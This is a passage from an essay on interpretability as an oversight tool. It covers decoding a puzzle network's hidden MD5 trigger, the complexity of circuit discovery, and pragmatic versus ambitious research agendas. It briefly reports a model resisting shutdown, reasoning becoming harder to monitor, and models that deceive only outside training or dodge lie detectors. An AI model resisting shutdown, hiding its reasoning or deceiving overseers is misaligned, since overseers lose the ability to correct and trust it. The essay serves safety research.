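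The rest was harder. The network has about 2,500 layers of weights, and many of its neurons only pass a value along. Alex merged these and made other simplifications, reducing about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then limited the range of values each node could take and translated the problem into true-or-false variables for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 but could go no further.

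Alex next considered what a puzzle designer would choose. The layer widths repeated 32 times, and he learned that many hash functions have 32 blocks. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. He compared the network's internal values with the codes from several common hash functions, and they matched the 16-byte codes from MD5.

He now knew the algorithm and the code that the secret text had to produce, but not the text itself. Every step of MD5 is easy to follow forwards, but working backwards leaves several possibilities at each step. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. In a simple circuit, a solver can often rule out most of these possibilities by looking at other gates. Cryptographers design hash functions to mix the bits so thoroughly that this doesn't help.

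Alex eventually found the answer by guessing. Hints in the puzzle suggested that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The answer wasn't among them, but it was among the pairs from a longer list. If the answer had been 20 random lowercase letters, there would have been about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses per second would have taken more than 600 billion years.

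Decoding the circuit was still valuable. Ordinary testing would almost certainly never have revealed the hidden comparison, but Alex found it in the last two layers almost immediately. An overseer could also disable it without knowing the secret, by making the last layer subtract 16 instead of 15. Each of the 16 results is always 0 or 1, so even a perfect match would then give 0, which proves that the edited network can never output anything positive. So for this network, a readable circuit can support the strongest claim in the table after a small edit.

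A language model's harmful outputs can take many forms, so they are unlikely to all pass through one comparison. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hash function, so triggers in trained models may be much easier to find than the one in Jane Street's puzzle. The puzzle shows only that readable steps don't guarantee that a trigger will be easy to find.

Alex also found that the network departs from MD5 on texts longer than 32 characters, because it stores the length incorrectly. Jane Street hadn't intended this. Someone who had checked only short texts would have named the algorithm correctly but wrongly predicted the network's behavior on longer ones. To find the cause, Alex had to match the neurons with the variables in MD5 and trace them block by block.

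### How hard is it to find a circuit?

The difficulty of finding an input extends beyond MD5. A ReLU network can imitate any circuit of logic gates because, when a and b are 0 or 1, a AND b is ReLU(a + b − 1) and NOT a is 1 − a. Deciding whether some input makes the network output 1 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether some input makes a logic circuit output 1. Computer scientists call such problems NP-hard. They know of no method that solves every case quickly, and most think none exists.

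Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that finding the circuit can be just as difficult. They studied many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons. In one version, the task is to find a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. A network with only 300 neurons has 2^300 possible sets, about 2 × 10^90. They prove that no method can solve the problem quickly in every case unless all NP-hard problems of this type have fast solutions.

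Many of the problems stay hard even when researchers limit features such as the size of the circuit, and accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems that remain useful. For instance, it is easy to find a circuit that works and has at least one neuron it can't do without:

1. Put the neurons in any order.
2. Remove them one at a time until the output changes.
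3. Put the last one back.

For a given input, removing neurons from a list one at a time until the output changes takes at most one run per neuron. It's faster to remove half the list at once, check whether the output changes, and keep halving the range where the change must occur. With a million neurons, that takes about 20 runs. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need, and removing neurons in a different order may give a different circuit.

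These are worst-case results, so circuits in trained networks may still usually be easy to find, just as solvers handle many large logic problems from engineering. Researchers do find small circuits in practice, but they usually can't show that they have found the smallest one, or that a circuit they found on some inputs will work on all of them.

### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

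An overseer who wants to rule out a harmful mechanism has good reason to hope for a full understanding of the model. With partial methods, researchers mostly find what they thought to look for. Full understanding might also reveal problems nobody had imagined. Barez and colleagues call research toward full understanding "ambitious interpretability", and contrast it with "pragmatic" research on particular safety tasks.

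The main objection to the ambitious approach is that researchers are still far from succeeding. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues left part of the computation unexplained even in a four-layer language model. Barez and colleagues warn of a widening "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They also list false confidence as a risk of the field, since an overseer with a partial explanation may trust a model more than an overseer with none would.

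Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from full reverse-engineering in 2025. Earlier that year, it had found that probes based on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and others on the team recommend that researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first, using more elaborate tools only if it fails.

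The team had already worked this way when Gemini appeared to resist shutdown in an experiment. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and changed its instructions. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. It had apparently come from ambiguity about which instruction to follow, and the researchers found this without analyzing a circuit.

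This approach gives quick feedback and has produced tools that people use, but it requires a measurable task that resembles the real danger. A probe that catches every example of deception in a test set may miss a kind of deception that the set doesn't include. The simplest methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may also become less reliable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence of the same problem.

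Gao and colleagues propose training a model with sparse weights so that it is easier to read from the start. Because this takes too much compute for the most capable models, they hope to learn from one smaller, fully understood model how such systems reason in general. That could help an overseer know what to look for in an ordinary model. But if the larger model has a mechanism that the smaller one lacks, studying the smaller one won't reveal it. Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones, which would connect the two more directly.

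The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that machines will find the explanations and use them, whether or not people can read them. *Returning to ARC*, by the center's executive director, describes a plan to explain why a model behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, then use the predictions to train it better. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. With an explanation that captured this, ARC could predict that the model would later stop telling the truth, even if every training example looked fine.

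The director argues that detecting a problem may not be enough, since developers might not have a good response to it. They could train the model until a lie detector stops reporting lies, but the model might only learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Developers could safely train against an explanation only if it captured the real cause of the behaviour. The director thinks ambitious interpretability is similar to ARC's project when researchers aim for explanations of that quality, but that ARC's approach is more likely to work.

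*Returning to ARC* estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that view, pragmatic work is worth doing and may well be enough, but someone should also prepare for the case where it isn't. A person who thinks a breakdown is much less likely, or that ARC's plan can't be ready in time, would reasonably put more effort into probes and monitoring.

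If ARC succeeds, its methods could estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in tests, such as the one permission check in 10,000, but they might not find the inputs that cause them. For Jane Street's network, a good estimate of the chance that a random text produces a positive output would be about 1 in 2^128. That estimate would be correct, but it should not reassure an overseer if someone who knows the two words that produce a positive output can type them in.
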